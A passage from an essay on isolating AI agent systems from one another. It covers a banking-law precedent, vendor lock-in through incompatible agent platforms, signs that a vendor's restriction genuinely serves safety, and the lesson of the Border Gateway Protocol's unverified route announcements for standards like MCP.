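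Banking offers a precedent for bulkheads imposed by law. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States limited how much a financial firm may have at stake with any single partner. A similar rule could limit how much money one firm's agents may commit with another's, but regulators would find it much harder to measure and limit the information that agents exchange.

### Do boundaries lock customers in?

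A vendor can also use isolation to keep its customers. It might forbid its agents to exchange messages with a competitor's and cite safety as the reason. Chan and colleagues point out that incompatible systems can help dominant companies shut out rivals. A restaurant, for example, can't transfer its profile and reviews from Yelp to Google. An agent's record of reliable work could be just as impossible to move. According to The Sociable, OpenAI has warned that without common standards, agents may end up in incompatible silos that limit both safety and progress.

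The objection is strong where the vendor controls the boundary. If a company can't move its agents' memories to another vendor, it has no replacement when the first one fails, so a boundary meant to limit faults may leave it more exposed to an outage. The objection is weaker where the customer controls the boundary. The company with 20 payment tools uses MCP for all of them but gives each team its own instance and credentials. It can connect any team to any tool, but chooses not to connect them all to the same one. Systems can share common formats while keeping their data separate, and common formats make a broken cell easier to replace.

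A customer can look for three signs that a vendor's restriction serves safety: the vendor's own products have to obey it, a competitor's agent can get through by passing the same security checks, and customers can export their data in a format that others can read. Law can also help. Chan and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act has encouraged messaging services and other platforms to work together, though it remains unclear whether similar rules could apply to agents.

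Open standards can also lock in their users. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send traffic, but the protocol does not verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally made it unreachable worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that providers have been slow to adopt a version that allows verification. A provider that leaves the common protocol loses traffic, and a safer one helps only once enough others have switched. If MCP or A2A had a comparable weakness, the company could not fix it alone, but it could put its own gateway between its agents and everyone else's.
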